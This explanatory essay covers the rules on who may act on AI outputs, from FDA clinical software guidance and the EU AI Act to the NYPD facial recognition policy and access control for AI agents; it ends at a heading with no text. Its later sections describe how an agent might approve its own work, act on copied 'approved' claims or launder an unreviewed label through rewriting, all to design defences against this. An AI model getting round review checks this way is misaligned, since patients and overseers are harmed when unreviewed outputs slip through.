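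*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper, published by an aerospace institute. One such paper is thin support for a claim about physicians today. But FDA's point about time doesn't depend on it, since a physician with two minutes can't read three trial reports. A better objection is that FDA has not defined "time-critical". Developers can only guess from the 24-hour example whether a risk over the next three days qualifies.

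### When software gives only one answer

The left-hand column of the table lists cases where FDA chooses not to enforce rules that it believes apply. Its 2022 guidance required software to offer a list of options, and the agency still considers that software giving a single specific recommendation fails Criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion).

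Cooley describes this software as non-device, which misses the legal difference. Covington, another law firm, correctly notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute. The agency could therefore start enforcing the rules again without a new law. Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the guidance, has since resigned (RealClearHealth, *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk*, 2026).

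Supporters of the change argue that the old rule produced bad software. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports that critics said the rule forced developers to add artificial choices even when clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. Adding two inferior antibiotics to a list, for example, gives the physician more to read and the chance to pick a worse drug. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported a broader complaint from former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb, who argued that the 2022 guidance could keep advanced tools out of electronic health records, where they would be most useful, by treating them as devices. RealClearHealth adds that more than 40 million rural Americans live in areas with too few primary care providers, and that these tools could help fill the gap.

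Opponents worry about who decides that only one option is appropriate. The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", so the developer makes the first judgement and has a commercial reason to decide in its own favour. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), a physician's commentary, warns that authority may gradually move to the software while liability stays with the physician. Goodman and Morgan expect many generative AI tools to reach clinics without the FDA review that the old policy would probably have required.

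FDA review is not strong proof of safety either. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (*The Regulatory Review*, 2026) reports that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI-enabled devices that FDA had cleared. The article still opposes weaker oversight, and it cites studies estimating that language models used for clinical decisions invent content in 8% to 20% of cases. Enforcement may also be light. *Bridging the gap*, a Viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes health systems that know some of their software falls under FDA's rules but continue as before because the rules are ambiguous and enforcement is limited.

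The relaxation seems reasonable for software that explains why it ruled out the alternatives. The physician would not have to choose among artificial options but could still notice if the software had wrongly excluded an alternative. FDA could make this explanation a condition of its discretion. That would make it harder for a developer to claim without evidence that only one option was appropriate.

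The guidance mentions AI only briefly, as one technique that a developer might need to describe. FDA has since started work on generative AI, and in August it published a discussion paper for comment (FDA, 2026). The paper would rate risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It also explores testing software somewhat as medicine tests trainee clinicians, first on knowledge and safe behaviour and then under clinical conditions. The paper sets no new requirements. Patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments by early November, Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

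### Laws that reserve decisions to people

FDA's criteria address the product. Other laws address the person who oversees the software or takes the decision.

The EU's AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between the provider and the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which rules out a junior clerk who can't overrule the system. It must also give those people the support they need.

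Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

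The value of a second check depends on its independence from the first. Suppose each reviewer catches 80 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4 get past both, compared with 20 if the second reviewer always agrees with the first. The Act requires separate checks but does not require the reviewers to come from different teams. Recital 73, part of its explanatory introduction, allows one of them to be the person operating the system.

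These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to high-risk uses such as biometric identification from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

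California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issue, may make that decision. A licensed dermatologist would therefore not automatically qualify to reject heart surgery. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

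| Test | FDA's criteria | EU AI Act | California SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Left to state law and the hospital | Overseers must have the necessary authority | Reserves the decision to licensed professionals |
| Competence | A licensed, registered or certified health professional | Necessary competence and training | A licence and competence in the specific issue |
| Information | The professional can review the basis for a recommendation | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | The professional must consider the individual patient's case |
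| Independence | No separation from the developer or user required | Separate checks by two people for remote biometric identification | No separation from the insurer required |

Independence is the weakest criterion in the table, because a physician employed by an insurer can meet SB 1120's requirements for licence and competence while working to a target for denials.

California enacted a law in September 2026 on firing decisions made by AI alone. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relied primarily on such a system, SB 7 would have required a human reviewer to examine its output and gather other relevant information. Without such a requirement, an employer could comply with a ban on AI-only decisions by having a manager approve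 the output without really reviewing it.

### Workers who must defend decisions they cannot change

A role can also carry responsibility for a decision without the power to make it. *From Tool to Agent* draws on interviews with 16 US workers (six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management) who had each used a workplace AI system for at least three months. The interviews took place at their workplaces and lasted about an hour and a half, and participants demonstrated how they used the software. The researchers sorted the accounts into 102 codes and compared who made each decision, who could challenge it and who had to explain it. A second coder independently checked part of the material and agreed closely with the first.

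All five finance workers used systems that approved or denied loans, often without a clear reason. One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer recalled two friends with very similar finances, one approved and the other denied, and could not tell them why.

Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed medical bills or natural disasters. They thought the software had missed important context, but it gave them few ways to add the facts or change the result. They had relevant experience and knew the customers' circumstances, but had no mandate to act on that knowledge.

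*From Tool to Agent* calls this mismatch accountability-authority asymmetry. It recommends explanations that workers can pass on to customers, including what would have to change for a different result. It also recommends a way to correct cases where the system overlooked something. An explanation alone would help a customer apply again but wouldn't help someone the system had wrongly refused, so the bank also needs to name someone who can reopen the case.

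Only the finance workers in the study had to relay decisions they couldn't change, and they all worked with loan software, so the problem may be partly due to lending itself. The researchers didn't interview the banks' managers above branch level, the system designers or the customers. Some banks may have had a way to make exceptions that these workers didn't know about.

In the healthcare interviews, several participants wanted software that gives a single recommendation to show alternative outcomes as well, or explain why it had not chosen them. Experienced clinicians wanted brief signals that they could check quickly, while trainees needed fuller reasons. A hospital that gives a consultant and a trainee the same authority over an output may therefore have to present it differently to each.

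### A worked authority matrix for a hospital

The hospital in this example is invented, and the powers of real nurses and physicians depend on local law. The hospital uses four classes of AI output: sepsis alerts in the emergency department, single antibiotic recommendations for stable patients on a ward, draft discharge summaries, and predictions that a patient will miss a clinic appointment. A software agent that manages appointments holds one of the four roles. A standing order is a pre-approved instruction that lets nurses carry out specified steps without asking a physician each time.

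| Output class | Receptionist | Nurse | Physician | Scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | May call the nurse or physician. Needs the nurse's review to move a patient up the queue, except under the major-accident plan. | May move the patient up the queue and take blood tests under a standing order. Needs a physician's order to give antibiotics. | May examine and treat the patient, or overrule the alert. | May page the nurse and physician. May not change the queue or order treatment. |
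| Antibiotic recommendation | May not act on it. | May check for allergies and question the choice. Gives the drug only on a physician's order. | May prescribe after checking the patient's record and the reasons for the recommendation. | May not act on it. |
| Draft discharge summary | May send it after a physician approves it. | May correct nursing notes. Needs a physician's review to change a diagnosis or medicine. | May edit and approve it for a patient they have treated. | May book the follow-up visits after a physician approves it. |
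| Missed-appointment prediction | May phone the patient. May give the slot to someone else only if the patient cancels. | May phone a patient whose condition makes a missed visit dangerous. May not release the slot. | May add standby appointments to their own clinic. May not release a patient's slot. | May send reminders. May not cancel, move or double-book an appointment. |

A nurse's authority to act on a sepsis alert is hard to set because waiting for a physician can harm the patient. Suppose that 20 of every 100 alerts are for patients who have sepsis, and a physician takes 30 minutes to arrive. Letting nurses take blood tests immediately is worthwhile because 20 patients get results half an hour sooner, while the other 80 only have a test they didn't need. If nurses also start antibiotics, the same 20 patients are treated earlier, but the other 80 receive a drug for an illness they don't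 have, and some may be allergic to it.

It is more realistic to limit the nurse to steps that cause little harm when an alert is wrong than to ask the nurse to review the basis for each alert before acting. A nurse has little time for that review in an emergency, which is why FDA counts urgency against such software. The hospital should also require a physician to answer the nurse's call within ten minutes, so that a patient with sepsis doesn't wait half an hour for an order. If it can't staff that, it has a much stronger case for a standing order covering antibiotics, provided that the law allows one and the order sets strict conditions. Staff may move a patient up the queue because of an alert, but they should never move a patient down because there wasn't one.

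The scheduling agent's cell is difficult for a different reason. The most efficient rule's errors fall on a small group of patients. Suppose a clinic has 40 appointments a day, and the software flags five patients who each have a 60% chance of not coming. If the agent double-books those five slots, each day it fills an average of three that would have been empty and creates an average of two clashes, in which both patients arrive for the same slot. Over 250 clinic days, that makes about 750 extra appointments and 500 clashes.

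The extra appointments would help people on the waiting list. But a clash happens only when a patient flagged by the software comes anyway. Many of these patients may have missed earlier visits because of shift work or unreliable transport, and they would wait longer than everyone else when they did attend. The matrix therefore classes the prediction as a lead-only output. It can prompt a reminder or phone call but can't justify giving away the patient's slot.

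The physician can still use the five predictions together. They imply three absences a day, so she might add two standby appointments at the end of the clinic for patients who agree to wait. If more people attend than the software predicted, she finishes late and the standby patients wait, but the patients it flagged keep their usual times. The hospital offers about one fewer appointment a day than it would with double-booking.

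## Writing the boundaries down

The hospital's matrix lets a nurse take blood tests after a sepsis alert "under a standing order". A nurse on her first night shift would need to know which tests the order covers, what to check before taking them, whom to call and whether the order is still in force. A matrix cell has no room for these details, so the hospital needs a fuller record for any cell where a mistake could seriously harm a patient.

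| Field | Entry for nurses and sepsis alerts |
|---|---|
| Output class | Sepsis alerts for adults in the emergency department |
| Permitted actions | Move the patient up the queue; take the blood tests listed in the standing order |
| Forbidden actions | Give antibiotics without a physician's order; move a patient down the queue because no alert appeared |
| Role that may act | Nurses who have completed the department's sepsis training |
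| Reviewing role | The physician on duty, who must answer the nurse's call within ten minutes |
| Evidence required | The time of the alert, and the temperature, pulse and blood pressure that the nurse measured |
| Exceptions | The senior physician on shift may suspend the blood tests if the laboratory is overloaded, and must log the time and reason |
| Owner | The head of emergency medicine |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, or the day the hospital changes the software if that comes sooner |

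Listing the forbidden actions is useful even though the nurse has authority to do only what the hospital has permitted, because a nurse under pressure may extend a permission to the next obvious step, which here is giving the antibiotic. The evidence field allows an auditor to check the decision later. If the file contains an alert and a blood test but no pulse or temperature, the nurse probably acted on the alert alone.

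The rule's owner is responsible for the rule and any delays it causes, and the physician on duty for the individual patient's treatment. Without a named owner, nurses who notice that the rule works badly have nobody to report it to.

An expiry date is meant to prompt a review of the rule, but the hospital must also plan for a missed review. If the nurses' authority lapsed because nobody reviewed the rule, patients with sepsis would wait for blood tests. The hospital should warn the rule's owner a month before the expiry date and keep this rule in force until someone replaces it.

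Authority to spend money should usually expire on a set date. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a new authorisation that covers only that month's payments and lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most it may transfer.

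### RACI charts and delegation schedules

Many organisations already have a RACI chart, which shows who is responsible for doing each task, who is accountable for the result, and who is consulted or informed. *Understanding Responsibilities in AI Practices* (2024), written by the New South Wales Government in Australia for the state's public agencies, includes several. In the row for approving an AI project's risk level and accepting the remaining risk, executives are accountable and are informed of the result, while managers do the work and consult the product owners.

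A benefits officer could learn from this chart who accepted the system's risks, but not whether she may refuse a claim because of the system's score. The chart has no columns for output classes, limits, exceptions or expiry dates, which is reasonable for a chart about running AI projects. Another of its rows calls for documented accountabilities for each AI solution, including appeals and evidence for decisions, so agencies still have to write the more detailed record themselves.

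Role lists for police forces in England and Wales leave a similar gap. Under the College of Policing's *Appendix 2* (2025), the chief constable authorises the purchase and use of an AI tool, and the head of information security must authorise its deployment. Officers and staff who use the tool follow force policy and professional standards, and use their own judgement about when to depart from the AI. Each force must decide what an officer may do with a particular output.

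A schedule of delegated powers is more precise about limits. *The Authority Resolution Framework* gives the example of a consumer-goods company's policy on discounts:

- up to 10% of list price, the country commercial manager may approve
- above 10%, the regional commercial director must approve
- above 25%, the regional director must approve and finance must also sign

An employee can see from this schedule who must sign off a 15% discount. But a limit works only if everyone calculates the discount in the same way. Suppose a product has a list price of €100 and a regular customer already pays €90. A further €9.50 off is 9.5% of the list price, which the country manager may approve. If finance staff calculate it from the €90 price, it is 10.6% and needs the director's approval.

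The schedule doesn't require the director to look at anything before approving. If software recommends a 20% discount because it predicts that a customer will leave, she can approve the discount without asking why the software made that prediction. A monetary limit also doesn't work for outputs with no amount attached, such as a facial-recognition match.

Dayos, another company in IMDA's framework, sorts support tickets by severity and by how easily someone can undo the result. Its AI agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer. A designated reviewer audits a selection of these tickets biweekly. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but a qualified engineer must approve it. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

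This table comes closer to an authority record because it connects classes of work to permitted actions and reviewers, but its definitions still need care. Dayos puts "access requests" in the lowest tier, where it treats everything as fully reversible, and puts changes to permissions in the highest. If granting an access request lets someone read a confidential file, withdrawing the access later doesn't undo the disclosure. The record would have to specify which kinds of access the agent may grant.

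### One search under the New York policy

The New York City Police Department's rules, *Facial Recognition* (2026), cover most of the fields in the hospital's record. The department revised them on 4 February 2026 to comply with an amendment to the city's law on surveillance technology.

Suppose a camera films a man robbing a shop, and the detective has a clear image of his face but no name. She can't search for him herself, because only trained facial recognition investigators, called examiners here, have access to the software. She sends an examiner the image, known as the probe image, with a case or complaint number.

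The examiner checks that the request fits one of six permitted uses. They include identifying a suspect, a missing person, a victim or witness, someone who has died, and a person under arrest who has no valid identification. The examiner then selects the best image. He may crop, rotate or brighten it, but may not alter the features the software measures. If the quality is too poor, he asks the detective for another image.

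The software compares the face with the department's arrest and parole photographs, excluding those from sealed arrests, and produces a pool of candidates. The examiner compares each one with the probe image by eye, looking at features such as the ears, hairline, scars and tattoos. If the examiner finds a possible match, the detective makes a detailed background check. The examiner submits the candidate to other examiners for peer review, and his supervisor then makes the final review. If they disagree, the supervisor tells staff to keep investigating. If no candidate remains, the detective receives a report of negative results.

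If the supervisor approves the candidate, the examiner attaches a "possible match report" to the detective's case file. The report includes the probe image and a notice that the match alone is not probable cause, the level of evidence US police need to arrest someone or obtain a warrant. The detective must find other evidence before making an arrest. The match is therefore a lead-only output, even after three stages of human review.

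Putting the notice in the report is better than leaving the rule in a manual, because a detective who takes over the case or a prosecutor who receives the file will see the limit without looking up the policy. But the notice protects people only while it stays with the match. If the detective phones a colleague with the man's name, the colleague may not hear the warning, and a machine-readable label would not help either.

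### Gaps in the New York policy

The policy uses "possible match candidate" both for everyone in the pool that the software produces and for a person who has passed the visual comparison, peer review, background check and supervisor's review. The detective may pursue only the second kind as a lead. An authority record should use a different name for each, because an email about a "possible match candidate" could refer to either.

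The department's record of the first check also has a weakness. The examiner must confirm that the request has a permitted purpose, but the detective who made it enters that confirmation in the case system. An auditor would have stronger evidence if the examiner entered it.

A bigger problem is that the policy doesn't define how much corroborating evidence the detective needs or require it to be independent of the match. Suppose she shows the shopkeeper six photographs, including one of the man in the report. The software selected him because he resembles the robber, so the shopkeeper may choose him for the same reason. The shopkeeper's choice adds a second piece of evidence to the file but does little to rule out a lookalike. US police have arrested innocent people after false matches with weak supporting evidence.

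Three officials decide on exceptions: the Chief of Department, the Chief of Detectives, and the Deputy Commissioner of Intelligence and Counterterrorism. They can approve a search of images outside the arrest and parole collection in a specific case if they can articulate a reason. They also decide whether a use that the policy didn't foresee is appropriate and lawful. Naming three senior people makes a casual exception less likely. But all three work for the department that wants the search, and the policy doesn't set an expiry date for their approvals or require a public count of them.

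The NYPD policy also has no expiry date for a possible match and no named owner for the rules as a whole. Supervisors are responsible for their own staff's proper use of the software, and officers lose access when their assignment no longer requires it.

The NYPD says it has never arrested anyone solely because of a facial recognition result. Even if this is true, it doesn't rule out arrests based on a match and one other piece of weak evidence. The policy gives no figures for searches, candidates rejected by peer reviewers or supervisors, or matches that later proved wrong. NIST's tests measure how accurately the software compares faces, but not how often these examiners catch its mistakes on grainy images from shop cameras.

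The policy's audit rules mostly concern misuse. Supervisors must inspect areas with computers at least once a shift, and internal affairs staff can ask for an audit of computer activity. These checks could catch an officer who looked up a neighbour, but they would miss a search that identified the wrong man if it had a permitted purpose, a proper login and three sincere reviews.

The department could learn more from a simple yearly table of searches, rejections at each stage, and reports followed by an arrest in a case that prosecutors later dropped because of mistaken identity. The last figure would miss undiscovered errors, but the public could still compare it with the claim that the safeguards work.

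### What the general standards require

A general standard has to suit both a police department and a shoe shop, so it can't name the roles for them. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary. It is under revision, but version 1.0 is still the published one. Under Govern 2.1, organisations should document roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks, and make them clear to staff. NIST's accompanying advice extends this to human oversight of systems in use.

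A company could satisfy Govern 2.1 with a well-written page about its risk committee and still have no rule on who may refuse a customer because of a score. The framework is about managing risk, and a rule about acting on outputs is only one thing an organisation might write in response.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. Shrestha, Harrell and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point report in *Toward Identifying Role-Aligned AI Governance Needs in Mixed-Trust Environments* that this standard too leaves the organisation to assign internal roles. They examined what leaders, engineers and system operators should do under governance guidance. They found that the guidance rarely assigns ownership of decisions to accept the remaining risk,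 declare a system ready to deploy or suspend it.

Shrestha and colleagues also cite a review in which only 5 of 61 studies of responsible AI governance explicitly addressed who does what, when and how. Their own analysis is exploratory and concentrates on settings where security rules prevent any one role from seeing all the evidence. A general standard could close part of this gap by requiring each organisation to name a role for these three decisions and list the evidence that role must see before deciding.

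IMDA goes further for software agents in its framework, now at version 1.5 (published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June). It recommends that each agent have its own identity, connected to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that the organisation record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. The agent's authority should normally last for a limited time or session and not be transferable. As a rule of thumb, people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and the organisation should record what they delegate.

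Under that rule, a clerk who may approve payments of up to £1,000 can't set up an agent to approve £5,000. Without a written delegation, the payment system might show only that "the finance agent" paid. An investigator would also need to know which clerk set up the agent, what limit applied that day and whether the clerk still worked there.

IMDA also recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually. If the approver is unreachable, or no approval rule covers a new kind of action, the organisation should block the action by default. Blocking is sensible for a payment, which can usually wait. For an agent that pages a physician about a sepsis alert, sending the page is the safer default. The record should therefore state the default for each output class.

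The framework recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. Few rejections may mean that people are approving without review, or that the agent makes few mistakes. The New York policy would benefit from the same measure, because a peer reviewer who never rejects a candidate either has an excellent examiner or is not checking the work closely.

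### When practice departs from the record

A record can have every field filled in and still be a poor guide to who decides. *The Authority Resolution Framework*, by the independent researcher Parviz Shariff, proposes a way to measure the difference between a complete record and a useful one. It represents each authority with six elements, shown here for the consumer-goods company's discounts.

| Element | Meaning | Discount example |
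|---|---|---|
| Actor | The role or software agent with the authority | Regional commercial director |
| Action | What the actor may or must do | Approve |
| Object | What the action applies to | A discount request above 10% |
| Domain-context | Where the authority applies | The markets the director covers |
| Justification chain | Where the authority comes from | The current pricing policy |
| DNA-coefficient | How far practice departs from the other five elements | A score that the company has to estimate |

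"DNA" is an informal name for an organisation's mix of formal and informal power. The justification chain is a useful addition to the hospital's record. If the company links each authority to the policy behind it, it can find every approval limit that needs checking when the policy changes. The six elements have no separate fields for a reviewer, forbidden actions or an expiry date, so the company would still need to add them.

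In Shariff's account, an organisation represents the same authority in five domains, and the versions can drift apart because different teams maintain them.

| Domain | What it covers | How the discount rule could drift |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Formal roles and informal influence | Sales staff still take difficult requests to the previous director |
| Business | The meaning of terms | Sales and finance calculate the percentage from different prices |
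| Process | Written procedures | Staff approve urgent deals by phone and fill in the system afterwards |
| Machine | Code and permissions | The pricing system still lists the previous director as the approver |
| Real world | What actually happens as a result | The director can't see the effect on profit until long after she approves |

The company would calculate the divergence score by comparing documented approvers with the people who actually decided, studying who communicates with whom, and interviewing staff about whom they consult. A score of zero means that practice matches the record exactly, and a separate flag gives the direction of any difference. A further check covers software agents, including who sets an agent's goals and limits and who controls the data it uses to check whether it may act.

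Suppose an auditor takes a random sample of 100 discounts above 10% from several thousand. The pricing system lists the regional director as the approver of every one. Emails and sales notes show that she decided 82 of them and that someone in another role decided 18. The divergence rate for this part of the evidence is:

18 ÷ 100 = 0.18, or 18%

An audit that used only the system's log would have found a rate of zero. Finding 18 cases in the sample is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 27%, so if next year's sample found 14, the company couldn't be confident that anything had improved.

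The rate counts every decision equally. If the director's 82 discounts cost the company €2,000 each and the other 18 cost €20,000 each, those 18 account for €360,000 of the €524,000 total, or 69%. The company should report both percentages, because 18% alone could look like a minor paperwork lapse.

It can be harder to record whether authority sits above or below the documented role. Suppose country managers decided 7 of the 18 while the director was on leave, and the previous director, who now works in marketing, decided the other 11. In the first group, authority sat below the documented role. The previous director is neither above nor below his successor, and in Shariff's example of a similar case, authority belongs to an individual instead of a role. The company would therefore learn more from a short description than from a flag.

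These 18 cases also need different remedies. In the 7 cases, the record probably names no deputy, and the company could add one. In the 11, the company has to find out why staff avoid the new director. They may be used to her predecessor, or he may know the customers better, in which case the company could make him a formal adviser while she decides. These counts don't measure whether the discounts were sensible.

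The 82 apparent matches may also include decisions where the director approved the software's recommendation without reading it. In any such cases, she had formal authority but perhaps not real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. The comparison would detect this only if the emails and notes showed who or what had shaped the decision.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* is a proposal by one independent author, Shariff, who plans a pilot but had not run one when he published the paper. He doesn't say how much weight each kind of evidence should carry in the combined score, so two auditors could give the same company different results. His comparison of logs with correspondence is the easiest part to use now, because it needs only a sample of decisions and someone to read the files. Mapping who writes to whom is more intrusive, and in some countries an employer would have to consult a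 works council first.

Shariff would require three people to confirm a score before a company uses it. Someone from the business checks that the written rule is current, an engineer checks that the logs are complete, and someone from compliance, audit or risk checks that the proposed use is proportionate. In the discount example, the engineer might find that staff had entered phone approvals a week late, which would change the order of events in the log.

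The company should investigate the 18 cases before it has an AI agent handle discount requests. An agent configured from the pricing system's list could send requests to the previous director or block his successor's approvals. Sales staff know about the change and can work around the outdated list, but the agent would rely on the list until someone corrected it.

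## Checking authority at the moment of action

Software can help enforce a written rule by checking each action against the rule's current version. At the hospital, the authority matrix lets a receptionist send a discharge summary once a physician has approved it. When she clicks "send", the software has to look up her role, identify the summary and check whether a physician has approved that version of it.

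### The check, step by step

Each output needs a label, a short record that the software stores with it. A draft discharge summary might have this one:

- class: discharge summary
- source: the drafting agent, using the patient's record
- review status: unreviewed
- expiry: 24 hours, because new test results could change the patient's medicines

A request names an actor (a person or an agent), an action and an object, which here is one version of the summary. The software then runs a check like this:

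```
check(actor, action, object):
    label = read_label(object)
    if label is missing:
        result = HOLD for the records manager
    else:
        rule = find_rule(role of actor, label.class, action, circumstances)
        if there is no rule, or the rule forbids the action:
            result = REFUSE
        else if the rule requires review and
                (label.review_status is not "approved" or label has expired):
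            result = HOLD for the reviewer named in the rule
        else:
            result = PERMIT
    log the time, actor, action, object, label, rule and result
    return result
```

The same summary can produce all three results.

| Request | Label when the request arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduling agent sends the summary | Unreviewed | Refuse, because the agent may not send summaries |
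| The receptionist sends it | Unreviewed | Hold for the physician |
| The physician approves it | Unreviewed | Permit, and change the review status to "approved" |
| The receptionist sends it | Approved | Permit |
| The receptionist sends it again two days later | Approved but expired | Hold for a new review |

The software also checks the physician's approval as an action. That approval should be the only way to change the review status, because a drafting agent that could edit the status could approve its own work.

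After a hold, the software should run the whole check again instead of releasing the waiting request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), points out that a withdrawn approval or a changed contact can make a queued message invalid. A change to the content should also void an approval, for example if someone edits a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg after the physician has approved the summary.

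*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to enforce this for payments. The software computes a digest, a short code that changes if the payee, amount or any other material detail changes. It ties the approval to that digest and issues a credential that works once, for that payment only. The white paper comes from ChainIT, which has its own payment platform. It illustrates the design with example payments and does not report a trial.

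Running totals, such as the public-complaints agent's daily limit of 100,000 rupees on unreviewed refunds, need a further precaution. Suppose the total stands at 96,000 when two requests for 3,000 arrive at the same moment. Each check reads 96,000, calculates 99,000 and permits the refund, so the two refunds together bring the total to 102,000. In the design by Blackburn and colleagues, the software reserves the first 3,000 before it looks at the second request, so it would find that the second exceeds the limit.

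### Why knowing who is logged in is not enough

Role-based access control gives permissions to roles, and people receive them by holding a role. When a receptionist changes jobs, the hospital removes one role instead of dozens of separate permissions. But checking only her role would have let her send the summary before the physician saw it, because the label changed between her three requests while her role stayed the same.

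Attribute-based access control checks properties of the person, the object, the action and the circumstances. The hospital could let a receptionist send a discharge summary if its review status is "approved", the approving physician has treated the patient and the approval has not expired. The receptionist's role is one of the attributes, so the hospital can keep its existing roles and add these conditions.

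With role-based software, the hospital could keep drafts in one folder and approved summaries in another, and let receptionists open only the second. That works for one condition, but three conditions, each met or unmet, could need eight folders, and someone would have to move a summary every time its status changed. Attribute-based rules avoid this but depend on more data being correct, such as the record of which physician treated the patient.

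The check also has to ignore claims of approval in the text. Suppose the drafting agent copies the sentence "Dr Shah has approved this summary" from an older document into the draft. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source entitled to approve one. The copied sentence might prompt someone to ask Dr Shah, but the software should check only the review status.

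Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that reads approved records, may use an outside service to process them, shares a draft with a reviewing agent and sends the finished report to a recipient. Each step gives information to a new party, so each needs its own check.

### Passing labels on to new outputs

Agents often produce outputs from other outputs. Suppose one of them summarises three documents about a patient.

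| Document | Review status | Who may read it | Expires in |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of medicines | Approved | Patient, physicians, nurses | 7 days |
| AI draft of the diagnosis | Unreviewed | Physicians, nurses | 1 day |
| Social worker's note | Approved | Physicians, social workers | 30 days |
| Summary of all three | Unreviewed | Physicians | 1 day |

The summary takes the strictest entry in each column, so its label is stricter than any of the three it came from. This rule belongs to information-flow control, a part of computer security that tracks data as programs copy and change it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives it as

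ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, ℓ is the label, and ⊔ picks the mildest label that is at least as strict as both. Combining trusted and untrusted data therefore gives untrusted data.

The rule is strict because software can't reliably tell which document influenced which sentence. The system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels messages, tool inputs and tool results, and applies those labels to the model's whole response. A tool runs only if the labels pass the check. *SafeFlow* (2026) applies labels to groups of agents. If two sources label an output differently, the software keeps both labels.

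Strict inheritance can make labels useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label. If an assistant reads one unreviewed note, all its outputs for the rest of the session might be labelled unreviewed, and physicians with hundreds to clear would soon approve them without reading them. In policing, a case report that mentions a facial-recognition match would be labelled lead-only, even if fingerprints had independently identified the suspect.

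The organisation therefore needs a way for a named reviewer, and no one else, to relax a label. The physician may mark the summary as approved after checking it against the patient's record. But she can't give the patient access to it while it still draws on the social worker's note, because only someone with authority over that note can do so. The log should show who relaxed the label, why they did so and what the label was before. The three original documents keep their own labels.

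Giving each agent only the documents it needs would also help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that measure how much information an output carries from each source, and milder labels for sources whose origin the software can verify. Relying on the amount of information is risky for a hospital, because one extra digit in a dose carries very little information but can badly harm a patient.

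### A rewritten draft that loses its label

In an invented example, a hospital's drafting agent writes 50 mg instead of 5 mg in a summary. A receptionist asks to send the summary, but the request goes on hold because no one has reviewed it. The hospital also has a letter agent that rewrites documents in plain language.

1. The letter agent asks for the draft and receives the text without its label.
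2. It writes a clear letter to the patient that still gives the dose as 50 mg.
3. The document system saves the letter as a new file with the default label for patient letters, whose review status is "not required". The hospital chose that default for letters about parking and appointment times.
4. The receptionist asks to send the letter. The software finds a rule that lets receptionists send patient letters, and permits it.

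The log shows an ordinary permitted action. The receptionist may even trust the letter more than the summary, because the letter reads better and no longer looks like a draft. Holding every unlabelled output would not have helped, because the letter had the wrong label.

The platform that runs the agents should set the new label based on everything the letter agent has read, and the agent should not be able to set or change it. The letter would then inherit the label "unreviewed" and be held until the physician reviews it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) also applies labels to what agents save to memory and retrieve from it, so a draft stored on Monday would still be labelled "unreviewed" when the agent retrieved it on Thursday.

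These systems can guarantee that software enforces a label, but not that the label is right. Zhou and Zhang list accurate labels and sound release rules among the systems' requirements. They also argue that tests should examine what an agent could do without authority, as well as what it did. If the letter agent's drafts happened to be correct in a thousand test runs, it would pass every one, but unreviewed doses could still reach patients.

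### Credentials for an agent that acts for someone else

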